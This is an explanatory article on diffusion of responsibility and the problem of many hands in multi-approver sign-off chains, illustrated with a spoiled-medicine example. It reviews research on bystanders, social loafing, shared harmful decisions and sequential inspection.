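# Diffusion of Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands in Sign-Off Chains

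## What is diffusion of responsibility in a chain of approvals?

Diffusion of responsibility is the drop in a person's sense of responsibility when other people share a task or decision. It matters wherever a rule requires several approvals for one act, such as selling a batch of medicine, building a bridge or releasing a powerful AI model. Organisations require the extra approvals because they expect more reviewers to catch more errors. If each reviewer takes the job less seriously because the others are there, the extra approvals add less safety than expected, and possibly none. A related difficulty, which political theorists call the problem of many hands, arises after something has gone wrong, when so many people had a part in the outcome that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it.

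The two ideas come from separate disciplines. Diffusion of responsibility comes from social psychology. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, used it to explain the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The problem of many hands comes from the study of government. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that when many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them, but he argued for still ascribing it to individuals. Other writers have since applied the phrase to engineering, health care, computing and, according to Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the ethics of garbage collection.

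### Approvers, advisers and kinds of check

A sign-off chain is a procedure in which several people or bodies review a decision, one after another or at the same time, before it takes effect. An approver is a person or body whose consent the procedure requires, while an adviser only makes recommendations. If the decision can go ahead despite someone's objection, that person is an adviser, whatever their job title or seniority.

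Suppose a company makes an injectable medicine, and no batch may leave the factory until the production manager, the head of the testing laboratory and the quality director have all signed its file. The file holds 200 pages of manufacturing records and test results. On page 140, the cold store's log shows nine hours above the permitted temperature, long enough to spoil the medicine. The laboratory had tested its samples before this happened, so its results don't show the damage. All three sign, the batch ships, and patients inject a drug that does not work. A statistician also read the file and sent the quality director a worried note, but she was only an adviser because the batch could ship over her objection.

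The company can run this chain in sequence, with the file passing from desk to desk, or in parallel, with three copies going out on the same morning. When two or more people inspect the same item one after the other, they carry out a sequential check. A check is blinded if the second inspector does not see the first one's findings, and non-blinded if they do. A sequential check can be blinded, as when the laboratory head receives a clean copy of the file with no marks from production, and a parallel check can be non-blinded, as when the three reviewers compare notes over lunch. Even in a blinded check, the second inspector usually knows that there is another inspector, which is enough for responsibility to diffuse.

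Nurses, who check many drugs in pairs, distinguish between primed and independent checks. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something that may influence the result, such as the dose she expects to see. In an independent check, as the consultancy Human Reliability (2024) describes it, the two verify the information separately and share nothing that could bias the second nurse. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, would drop the word "primed" because they think some priming is unavoidable. A pill count can be independent, because a nurse can write down her number before she sees her colleague's. But when a nurse compares a label with a prescription, she must read one first, and that reading sets up an expectation about the other. A good procedure can only weaken this expectation, for example by having people read a number from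 right to left.

The same article defines a check more strictly than most workplaces do, as a comparison of information from two sources. A double check is the same comparison done twice, whoever does it. By this definition, a form can have three signatures without anything having been double-checked. If the production manager compares the temperature log with the permitted range, the laboratory head compares the test results with the specification, and the quality director looks only to see that both have signed, the form shows three approvals but each comparison was made only once.

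### Four failures in one batch

The term "diffusion of responsibility" could cover four different things that may have gone wrong with the batch.

Each approver may feel less responsible because others must also sign. The laboratory head knows that two colleagues must approve the decision too, so it seems to her only a third hers, or hardly hers at all. The psychological term "diffusion of responsibility" refers to this feeling.

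Each approver may have checked less. One might go through a 200-page document in ten minutes when she would have taken an hour as the only approver. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means spending less effort on a shared task than on the same task done alone. An observer could detect it by timing her, without asking about her feelings.

Outsiders may be unable to say whom to blame. When an inspector arrives, each of the three can point to the other two. Blame in this sense is something other people assign, and it depends on what they can find out and whom they happen to notice.

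In some cases, no one may be to blame. Suppose instead that the temperature log is spotless, but a supplier has altered the rubber in the stoppers, and the new rubber reacts with the drug. All three approvers read every page with care, but the file has no page on stoppers because the procedure dates from when the company made its own. One can reasonably say that the company should have caught the change, but struggle to name a person who did wrong. Some philosophers reserve the term "problem of many hands" for this kind of case. Under the definition by van de Poel, Royakkers, Zwart and their co-authors, quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome while none of the individuals can. Thompson's looser version covers any case in which the number of contributors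 makes it hard to identify who is responsible. The original spoiled batch, where three people plainly skipped a page, fits only the looser version.

Separating moral responsibility from blame requires a test for responsibility itself. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard account, in which people are morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An approver who never saw page 140 because he never opened the file therefore has no excuse. The approvers in the stopper story have a good one, unless keeping the procedure up to date was part of their job.

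These four things often occur together, so people confuse them, but any of them can occur without the rest. A production manager might not care about the batch or feel any responsibility for it, yet find the nine hours on page 140 because he habitually compares every reading with its limit. A quality director might lie awake thinking about the patients, but have fourteen files to clear by Friday and sign this one unread. She feels fully responsible for the decision but does almost no checking, and she is to blame. Outsiders may misjudge both people. Newspapers may blame the director because her name is last on the form, even if the laboratory head removed page 140 before the file reached her.

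People can't always tell from their feelings what influences their own conduct. When Darley and Latané exposed students to a staged seizure, the students were slower to report it if they believed others could hear it too, yet they said afterwards that the presence of others had not affected what they did. The researchers explained the delay as the result of a drop in felt responsibility.

Moral responsibility does not divide among people the way a feeling of responsibility might. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* describes two assassins who independently shoot a mayor, and either bullet alone would have killed her. Each assassin is fully responsible for the death. The article adds that people tend to treat responsibility as if it came in a fixed amount, so that finding one culprit reduces the guilt they assign to the next. If that is right, a laboratory head who feels one-third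 responsible and an inspector who assigns her one third of the blame are making the same mistake, since she is no less responsible for skipping the page when her two colleagues skip it too.

### Answering for a signature

Thompson's 2014 article discusses two of these four failures together. People who act among many hands are less likely to see that they bear some responsibility, and others are less likely to hold them to it. Thompson distinguishes responsibility, by which he means having contributed to the outcome, from accountability, and he wants the people who answer for a failure to be those who contributed to it. Accountability here means being liable to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. It is a feature of a person's position, and rules can create it. Named accountability is a rule that makes one identified person answerable for an approval. For example,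 a rule might require the quality director to answer for every batch, no matter who missed the page. The inspector would then know whom to question. The rule would not put the director at fault, and whether it would make her read more carefully is an empirical question.

She could not redo everything herself. She lacks the laboratory's instruments and training, so she has to take its results largely on trust. Reasonable reliance is trusting another person's check with good reason and no sign of trouble. From outside, it can look just like diffusion of responsibility, since in both cases a person does less because someone else is on the job. Her reliance is reasonable when she knows something about the laboratory, such as that it is competent and has reported bad results before, whereas diffusion can happen merely because she thinks somebody else is checking.

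Even a flawless batch will harm a few patients, for example through allergic reactions. The risk that remains after safeguards is the residual risk, and someone must accept it before a release. Each of the three approvers may therefore be using one signature both to vouch that the file contains no mistakes and to accept a known risk. Those who sign last may assume that an earlier approver accepted the risk, while the earlier ones assume that the last approver is responsible for accepting it.

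In logic, an agent has counterfactual responsibility for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. All three approvers have this responsibility for the spoiled batch, because any one of them could have stopped it by refusing to sign. Naumov and Tao (2025) reach the same conclusion about ten of the American colonies in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. The assembly, the governor and the English king could each stop a bill, so all three were responsible for any bill that became law.

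The formal test gives a different result for refusals. Suppose the batch is sound, but the production manager, who signs first, wrongly refuses it and patients go without. He could not have guaranteed its release, since either colleague might have refused after him, and the colleagues never got to decide. By that test, nobody is responsible for the shortage. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, find this pattern in American states where a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support the petition. When the board, which acts first, turns down an innocent prisoner, neither party could have guaranteed the rescue, a result the paper calls a responsibility gap.

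In this work, "diffusion of responsibility" means any outcome that leaves two or more agents counterfactually responsible, regardless of what they felt. Three approvers who agonised over every page would still count. The test for responsibility also measures power rather than fault. Under this test, all three approvers in the stopper story are responsible because each could have refused to sign, though none had any reason to. The production manager who wrongly refused a good batch is not responsible, though most people would blame him.

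### When the second check fails for another reason

Two people may both miss an error because they share a blind spot, even if neither has loafed. If the cold-store log prints its temperatures in a confusing format, it will mislead both readers in the same way, however hard they try. Pfeiffer and colleagues mention noise, confusing drug labels and confirmation bias (the habit of seeing what one expects) as disturbances that can affect both checkers at once.

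The second checker may also see the problem but defer to rank. The laboratory head notices the nine hours, sees that the quality director has already signed, and either concludes that the director must know something or does not dare to raise it. Either way, what she noticed never reaches the file. Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008) drew on 991 drug error reports and 40 interviews with health professionals in one hospital in northern England. It identified deference to authority and reduced responsibility as separate themes in what staff said about double checking, alongside automatic processing and lack of time. Such interviews show that staff recognised several causes, but they cannot show how many errors each one produced.

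Security researchers make a similar distinction. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites could increase the risks they were there to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, gives Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Common-mode error is the shared blind spot, where one fault defeats several safeguards together. Social shirking is another term for loafing. Overcompensation happens outside the check. In the factory example, workers on the production line would start to take more chances because three people are going to look at the result.

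Loafing, shared blind spots and deference need different remedies, so it helps to know which one caused a failure. Making each person's work traceable might reduce loafing, but it wouldn't help two honest readers misled by the same log. They need a clearer log or a colleague who works from a different source. Having the junior person sign first might reduce deference. An accident file with three signatures and one missed page will rarely show which problem occurred, but a trial could. The laboratory head would check files with planted errors, some alone and some as one of three approvers. If she catches an error alone but misses the same kind as one of three, she is loafing. If she and her colleagues miss it in both settings, they share a blind spot. If she mentions it privately but leaves it off the form, she is deferring to rank.

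## Do people feel less responsible when others share a decision?

Psychologists first studied shared responsibility in bystanders, who have no formal part in any decision. Economists later ran experiments in which people jointly decided whether to harm someone for money, which is much closer to a sign-off chain. In both settings, people often behaved worse when others were involved. But none of the participants were approvers, so the results may not apply directly to sign-off chains.

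### The seizure experiment

The 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted Darley and Latané's research. The *New York Times* had reported that at least 38 people witnessed the attack and that none of them phoned the police. Commentators blamed apathy, but Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation. Each witness could see lights and figures in other windows but could not tell what those people were doing. Someone in that position might feel only partly responsible for helping, expect little blame for doing nothing, and assume that somebody had already called.

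The main comparison involved 52 women taking psychology courses at New York University. Each sat alone in a small room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and only one microphone was on at a time, so no student could find out what any other listener was doing. The experimenter said he would not be listening, which removed the one person who was obviously responsible. One recorded student mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes his microphone went dead.

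| Who the student thought could hear | Students | Reported before the microphone went dead | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| Her and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Her and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In the experiment, every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of those who believed four others could hear it never did. The difference in speed between students who thought they were alone and those who thought one other person was listening was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence about checks by two people.

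The victim needs only one listener to help. Darley and Latané calculated the chance that at least one would as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the probability that one listener has acted by a given moment and n is the number of listeners. After 45 seconds, the chance was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. Based on the shares in the table, the chance of help by the time the microphone went dead was about 85% whether one, two or five people were listening. The formula assumes that listeners act independently, and 31% of 13 students is only four people. A sign-off chain has the same structure, since one refusal is enough to stop a batch. If approvers behaved like these students, adding a second and third signature would not make a refusal more likely.

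The researchers later gave the students a checklist of thoughts they might have had, and the answers did not differ significantly between the conditions. Many of the students who never left their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that these students had still been trying to decide.

### When company matters less

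Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 effect sizes from studies with more than 7,700 participants. Their overall estimate was g = −0.35, which means that people in company helped less than people alone by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference. The estimate comes from a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study measures the same underlying effect. This is a strong assumption, because the size of the effect depended on the situation. It was smaller when people thought the situation was dangerous, when the attacker was present, when the bystanders were not strangers, and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. In some dangerous emergencies, company did not reduce helping at all.

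The magazine The Psychologist described one such experiment by Fischer and three colleagues, in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with a passive companion. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues' explanation for such results is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and the alarm they feel pushes them to act. A spoiled batch of medicine may be just as dangerous, but the only sign of it is a row of temperatures on page 140, which won't alarm someone who is skimming.

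People also seem to reason about what the others know. The Psychologist reported that Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and their colleagues had over 2,000 online volunteers, in groups of two or five, play an economic game that simulated a bystander situation. They concluded that the bystander effect has a large strategic component, because people think about what other bystanders know as well as whether they are there. By this reasoning, if the statistician in the factory example writes openly to all three approvers, each knows that the other two have read her warning and may leave the matter to them, whereas if she writes only to the quality director, the director knows that nobody else will act.

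None of this shows that victims in a crowd get no help, which is the popular lesson of the Genovese case. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and the odds that someone would help rose by about 10% with each additional bystander. Even a calming gesture counted as intervention, and the cameras mostly covered nightlife and business districts. The researchers caution that they did not test whether each person becomes less likely to help when others are present. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most did nothing.

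The two results are compatible. Each person can do less while the group as a whole does more, if individual willingness falls slowly enough as the group grows. In the seizure experiment it fell so fast that extra listeners brought no gain, whereas on the streets there was more help when more bystanders were present. People on a street can see the fight and one another, unlike the students in the experiment or approvers working through copies of a file at separate desks.

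### How groups share out responsibility

Members of a group share the result of their decision, unlike bystanders, who share only a chance to help. *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives* (Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco, 2002) reports that Mynatt and Sherman compared decisions by individuals and groups in 1975 and found that group members took more risks and felt less responsible when the consequences were bad.

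Forsyth and colleagues tested how that loss of responsibility depends on group size. They put 122 students into groups of two, four, six or eight, gave them what they called a group intelligence test, and told each group at random that it had done very well or badly. Each student then divided 100 points of responsibility for the result among all the members. Students kept an average of 51.8 points for themselves in pairs, 27.6 in groups of four, 17.8 in groups of six and 13.0 in groups of eight. These are close to equal shares, which would be 50, 25, 16.7 and 12.5.

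The method accounts for some of this pattern. Anyone who divides 100 points evenly among eight people must give herself about 12, even if she feels entirely responsible. A student who thought the two assassins in the mayor example were each fully to blame could not record that view. The students also rated each member's contribution on a scale from one to five, where a high rating for one person did not limit the rating for another. Their ratings of their own contribution fell much less, from 4.4 in pairs to 3.6 in groups of eight, and only the groups of eight differed significantly from the rest. Contribution is not the same as responsibility, but the comparison suggests that the steep fall in points exaggerates how much less responsible the students felt.

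In groups told they had failed, students who described themselves as the leader took 42% of the responsibility and the others took 24%. After success, the gap was small and not significant. The students chose these labels after hearing the result, so some may have called themselves leaders because they already felt responsible. Students who named somebody else as leader took 20% of the responsibility, while those who named no other leader took 32%. Group size explains part of this difference, because members of pairs rarely named their partner as leader and took about half the responsibility anyway.

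A person's place in the sequence may matter too. Forsyth and colleagues describe a 1971 study by Zander in which boys made domino designs in groups of three. All three did much the same work, but the boy who placed the first domino felt more responsible for the group's performance than the other two. This suggests that the production manager, who signs first, feels more responsible than the two who sign after him, though a domino game is weak evidence for this.

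### Harm that needs two people's consent

Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, used a game closer to a sign-off chain. A receiver chose one of ten lettered options without knowing what each letter stood for. One option paid each player €10, another paid the receiver €3 and the sender more than €10, and the rest paid the receiver nothing. The sender knew what the letters stood for and sent a message pointing to either the fair option or the selfish one. In one version the selfish message was a lie, and in another it truthfully stated that the receiver would get €3. Almost every receiver followed the message. The researchers varied the sender's reward to find the smallest gain for which each sender would send the selfish message.

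With two senders, the selfish message went out only if both chose it, and they could not communicate. Either one could therefore prevent the harm, as any approver can by refusing to sign. Even so, paired senders required €1.40 less on average to send the selfish message than lone senders did, a large difference given that the average across all senders was €3.28. Paired senders also rated the message as more acceptable (2.97 against 2.33 on a five-point scale), and those who had sent it reported less guilt (2.68 against 4.23 on a seven-point scale). The guilt comparison is the least reliable because it includes only people who chose to send the message. It also rests on few cases, since lone senders delivered only 17 selfish messages and pairs only 11.

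In a further version, a second sender shared the profit and delivered the message but had no say in its content. The deciding sender then required €3.95, close to the €3.43 that lone senders required in the same version of the game and well above the €2.10 for active pairs. Senders became more willing to cause harm only when another person also had to consent, not when someone else merely shared the profit. In a sign-off chain, a second approver may therefore ease the first one's conscience in a way that a silent beneficiary does not. The game did not test the effect of an adviser who speaks up.

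Behnk and colleagues report that Dana, Weber and Kuang found a similar effect in 2007. Two people dividing money with a third chose more selfishly when the unfair division needed both their votes. Groups that could talk before deciding lied or kept money more often than individuals in some experiments and less often in others. People who talk can spread excuses, but they can also remind each other of a norm, so a result from pairs who didn't talk may not hold for approvers who meet.

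People have a different excuse when one member's agreement decides for the whole group, because the harm may happen whatever they choose. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money for agreeing to the killing of mice. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and the group's eight mice all died if even one member agreed. A significantly higher share of people agreed in groups than alone.

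A person is pivotal when her choice changes the outcome. Under this rule, a refusal saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If each of them refuses half the time, that happens once in 128 rounds, so someone who dislikes the killing can reasonably think that refusing would only cost her the money. In a related working paper, Falk and Szech asked participants whether they expected to be pivotal and found that these beliefs were a main driver of the results. The effect also grew when people repeated the experiment. Behnk's senders did not have this excuse, because each could always block the selfish message alone. They still required less to do harm, and Behnk and colleagues acknowledge that models based on being pivotal do not clearly predict this.

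### Feeling in control

The presence of others may also change how people experience their own actions. "Sense of agency" is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. Beyer and colleagues have argued that this feeling weakens when another person could also act. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, a brain-imaging study from the same group, people played a game in which they could lose points. They reported less agency when a co-player was present, whether they lost many points or few. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that players were blaming the co-player to excuse themselves, because the drop should then have been largest after the worst losses. They proposed that another player's presence weakens the feeling while a person is still planning what to do. *Social Agency as a continuum*, a review, connects this model to the bystander effect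 and social loafing. The connection is plausible, but the game did not measure either behavior.

Orders can have a similar effect. In the experiments in *Only giving orders?*, one participant told another what to do, and some of the actions caused electric shocks. The people acting then estimated the time between the action and its result. They gave longer estimates when they followed orders than when they chose freely, which is an indirect sign of a weaker sense of agency. The two participants swapped roles, so neither had real authority over the other. A production manager told to sign by a quality director who does have authority over him may feel even less that the decision is his.

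In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten flights and, in each one, had up to seven seconds to choose an action that might save the drone. A simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving some people with six actions and others with four, two or one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. People with only one action left felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but the researchers found no significant difference between those with two, four and six. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, so those with one action had in practice no choice. The number of actions made no difference to how responsible participants thought the system's developer was. The participants were not trained overseers and no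 real drone crashed, so professionals might respond differently.

### From bystander to approver

The students in the seizure experiment had no assigned duty. They were anonymous, had a few minutes to act, and didn't have to account to anyone for staying in their rooms. An approver has an assigned task and usually more time to do it. The batch stays in the factory until she acts, and her name goes on the form.

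These differences remove one of the bystander's reasons for doing nothing. A witness can assume that someone else has phoned the police, but the quality director cannot assume that someone else has signed for her. However, the procedure only forces her to sign, and nobody can tell from her signature whether she read the file. She can still assume that the laboratory head has read page 140, just as a student could assume that another listener had gone for help, because she can't see what the laboratory head did and the student couldn't see what the other listeners did. The analogy with bystanders therefore fails for signing but may hold for reading. The bystander experiments did not measure anybody's checking, so they cannot settle whether approvers read less when others also sign.

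The bystander's second reason, that any blame will be slight, is weaker for an approver whose name is on record, but that doesn't establish that being named improves her judgment. Fischer and colleagues found a smaller bystander effect in some situations, which sign-off chains only partly resemble. Approvers usually know one another, which should make the effect smaller, but the warning signs in a file are easy to miss, which should make it larger.

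Approvers also tend to have different expertise, and the evidence on how this affects responsibility is mixed. In a side condition, Darley and Latané's students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward, and all five still reported the seizure. But Forsyth and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Schwartz and Clausen that found bystanders were less likely to get involved when someone with special training was there. Five students are too few to outweigh that finding, and a production manager might well leave the difficult pages to the laboratory head.

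Behnk's result on paired senders applies best to sign-off chains because each sender had a fixed role, had to make a choice and could block the harm alone. No superior in the game could later demand an explanation, however, so the effect might be smaller where approvers are accountable. The senders knew exactly what harm they were agreeing to, which makes the result more relevant to accepting a residual risk than to overlooking an error. If the file is flawless and the three approvers must decide whether a known rate of allergic reactions is tolerable, each might accept a higher rate than she would if she decided alone.

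The mouse experiment applies only where the veto is weak. In a true sign-off chain one refusal stops the batch, so no approver can say it would have shipped anyway. But if the quality director expects the company to replace her with someone more willing to sign, her refusal may seem as pointless as one refusal among eight. Refusal may also exist only on paper. If the form has a box for rejecting a batch but nobody in the factory has ever ticked it, the director may feel she has no more choice than the overseers in the drone study who had only one button left.

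## Do people check less carefully when someone else is checking too?

In laboratory experiments, whether people checked less carefully when someone else was also checking has depended mostly on what they could see. People who monitored an automated system side by side checked it less than people who monitored it alone. In experiments so far, people who inspected something after a colleague sometimes eased off when they could see the colleague's results and those results looked reliable. Researchers found no loss of effort when the second checker could not see the first checker's results. Even when the second checker eased off, a pair usually found more errors than one person alone.

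### Shouting in a group

In an early experiment, Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope. One person averaged 63 kg, but eight people together managed only 248 kg, less than four times as much. Either each of them tried less hard, or they pulled at slightly different moments and in slightly different directions.

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, had students make noise to separate the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination. They first asked groups of six men to clap or cheer as loudly as they could for five seconds. Each man produced 71% as much sound pressure in a pair as he did alone, 51% in a group of four and 40% in a group of six. The drop could still have come from either cause, because sound waves can cancel one another out and voices can point in different directions or peak at different moments.

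In the next experiment, 36 men wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of people shouting, so none of them could hear himself or anyone else. On some trials the researchers told one man that others would shout with him when he was actually shouting alone, so poor coordination could not reduce the noise. With one imagined partner, the men shouted 82% as intensely as they did alone, and with five imagined partners 74%. In real groups the sound per person fell further, to 66% in pairs and 36% in sixes. Reduced effort therefore explains 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in real pairs and 26 of the 64 lost in real groups of six, and poor coordination explains the rest.

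Most of the drop in effort came with the first imagined partner, and adding four more lowered effort by only another eight points. If careful reading followed the same curve, each person's effort would fall more when going from one approver to two than from two to six. But a noise experiment is weak evidence about reading.

Latané and colleagues considered several reasons for the lost effort. The men may have suspected the others of slacking and refused to do more than their share. They may also have tried to make only enough noise, rather than as much as they could. The researchers doubted this because the men, when asked, kept saying they were supposed to shout as loudly as they could.

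The remaining explanation, which has the clearest consequences for checking, is that sharing credit weakens the incentive to make an effort. Suppose n people shout together, nobody can measure any one voice, and the group shares the credit for its noise equally. A man who shouts harder then gets only 1/n of what his extra effort earns, so in a group of six his incentive is a sixth of what it would be alone. He also gets 1/n of whatever the others earn, whether he tries or not. The researchers inferred that people would work equally hard in groups of any size if someone could identify and reward each person's contribution.

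Their article also mentions a 1977 experiment that is closer to reviewing a document. Petty, Harkins, Williams and Latané had people evaluate poems and editorials. Those who worked as one of several unidentifiable evaluators reported less mental effort than those who had sole responsibility. The experiment's evidence for this was only people's own impressions of how hard they had thought.

### What makes loafing more likely

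Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, draws on Karau and Williams's 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies of social loafing. People loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual work, when they care little about the task, when they expect a partner to do well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. The typical effect is moderate.

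A double check duplicates work on purpose, and organisations try to choose good checkers, so two of these conditions are usually present. The procedure determines whether anyone can evaluate the work. The quality director's signature does not show whether she read the file, so under this theory her reading would be almost as anonymous as one voice among six. The laboratory head has more reason to work hard, because nobody else in the chain can judge whether the test results make sense.

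Working with others can also increase effort. People often do better on simple, well-practised tasks when others are present, and some try to outdo their partners when everyone can see the individual results. People may work harder to make up for a partner who performs badly, which psychologists call social compensation. People also loaf less on difficult tasks, because they feel the group needs them. A double check could set off any of these reactions, so we cannot predict from theory alone whether the second checker will do more or less than she would by herself.

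### Two people watching one machine

Two aviation experiments, published in 2000 and 2001, found that two pilots sharing the job of monitoring an autopilot noticed no more of its failures than one pilot working alone. The researchers suspected that each crew member cross-checked the autopilot less than a lone pilot would, but they counted only the failures noticed, not how often pilots checked.

Cymek later measured the checking itself in the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants did several jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant control room, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had used a similar setup in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, where 36 people did three such jobs at the same time. In the 2018 experiments, some participants monitored the system alone and others had a partner. Cymek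 told some of those with partners that only the team's performance would count, and told the rest that they would each get feedback on their own performance.

Participants who expected only a team result made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even when Cymek combined both partners' findings, the pairs did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more than one person did. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to change their behaviour.

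Cymek's result fits the shared-credit explanation. Cymek kept the task and the partner the same and changed only whether someone would evaluate each person's monitoring. For a sign-off chain, the result gives more support to telling approvers how many problems they caught and missed than to just printing their names on a form.

### Checking after a colleague

Partners who monitor a machine together can each assume that the other is watching at that moment. In a sequential check, each person has to go through the item herself, so she may be less likely to make this assumption. Experiments on sequential checks have had more varied results.

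In a 1997 study that Cymek reviews, Conte and Jacobs timed people as they checked a document for errors. When a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, the second reader spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the earlier reviewer was less reliable.

Bertović (2016) found no loafing in a simulated test of materials. Participants searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for flaws such as cracks and pores. In one experiment, people who expected a second inspection to follow theirs found as many flaws as people who worked alone. In another, second inspectors who were told that their colleague was highly experienced found about as many flaws as those told only that someone else had gone before them.

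Cymek explains the second null result by pointing out that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, so everyone could see that he missed some, whatever they had heard about his experience. That is plausible and agrees with Conte and Jacobs, but this experiment had no group of people working alone, so both groups of second inspectors could have loafed equally without the comparison showing it. Bertović's experiments also counted the flaws people found, not the time they spent looking.

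Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared blinded and non-blinded checks in a simulated chemical works. Participants did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemicals, either alone or as one of two successive checkers. In the blinded version, neither checker made less effort than people working alone. In the non-blinded version, the second checker saw the ratings of a partner who made almost no mistakes, and checked substantially less. This effect grew as participants learned how reliable the partner was. The second checker also missed more of the partner's overlooked defects than people working alone did.

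The second checkers also had two other tasks, but they didn't put the effort they saved on checking into the parallel task that was theirs alone. The results therefore don't support the idea that they were sensibly moving effort to where it was needed. People who checked first, and knew that a partner would see their decisions, did not ease off.

Some of this reliance may be reasonable, since the second checker has seen dozens of correct ratings and another full check is unlikely to find anything. But a partner with a good record can still be tired or distracted, and that is when the organisation most needs the second check.

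### Searching simulated mammograms

Cymek designed the 2024 experiments to test whether people would still ease off when they had only one task. The job imitated reading mammograms, where two radiologists often examine the same X-rays. Participants searched blurred, grainy images for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and tried to ignore the letter F, which stood for similar-looking harmless tissue. They could sharpen only a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it, so Cymek could record how much of each image they uncovered and for how long. Of the 320 images, 32 contained a target. A coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long, but they could continue.

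Some participants worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. They logged in together, and the second inspectors waited about eight minutes for a first batch of images to arrive, but the computers were not connected. Cymek calculated the team results afterwards by combining the records of a first and a second inspector, counting a target as found if either had marked it.

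In the blinded experiment (60 participants in the final sample), inspectors could not see each other's marks and knew that only the team's combined performance would count. According to the theory, both should have put in less effort. In the non-blinded experiment (57 participants), the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but that Cymek had scripted. They correctly showed every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a dependable colleague had suddenly lost concentration. That left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

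| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: share of image uncovered | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Blinded: targets found, out of nine per quarter | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Non-blinded: share of image uncovered | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Non-blinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Non-blinded: targets found, out of nine in the last quarter | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
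| Non-blinded: false alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

In the blinded experiment, knowing that someone else would do the same work was not enough to make inspectors put in less effort. Inspectors in pairs uncovered as much of each image as people working alone and took about as long. They found slightly more targets, but the difference was not significant.

In the non-blinded experiment, the second inspectors spent significantly less time per image than the first inspectors. The first inspectors spent somewhat longer than people working alone and the second inspectors somewhat less, but neither difference was significant, so neither group loafed by the usual definition. Cymek suggests that people may try harder than they would alone when they expect a colleague to see their work, although the first inspectors' extra time narrowly missed significance.

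The second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than anyone else. Seeing a partner's accurate marks seems to have made them reluctant to add their own. In this task that was mostly an improvement, because they did not find significantly fewer real targets. In a sign-off chain the same reluctance could be harmful, because a quality director who sees two clean approvals may need more evidence before she raises a doubt than she would with an unmarked file.

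Cymek also asked participants how hard they had tried. In the non-blinded experiment, second inspectors agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 against 6.12 on a seven-point scale). Cymek takes this as a sign that second inspectors chose to check more quickly, perhaps because they saw their job differently. If so, managers could change this behaviour by explaining the job better or giving feedback. But the difference fell just short of significance even on a one-sided test, and second inspectors rated their overall effort as highly as the other participants did.

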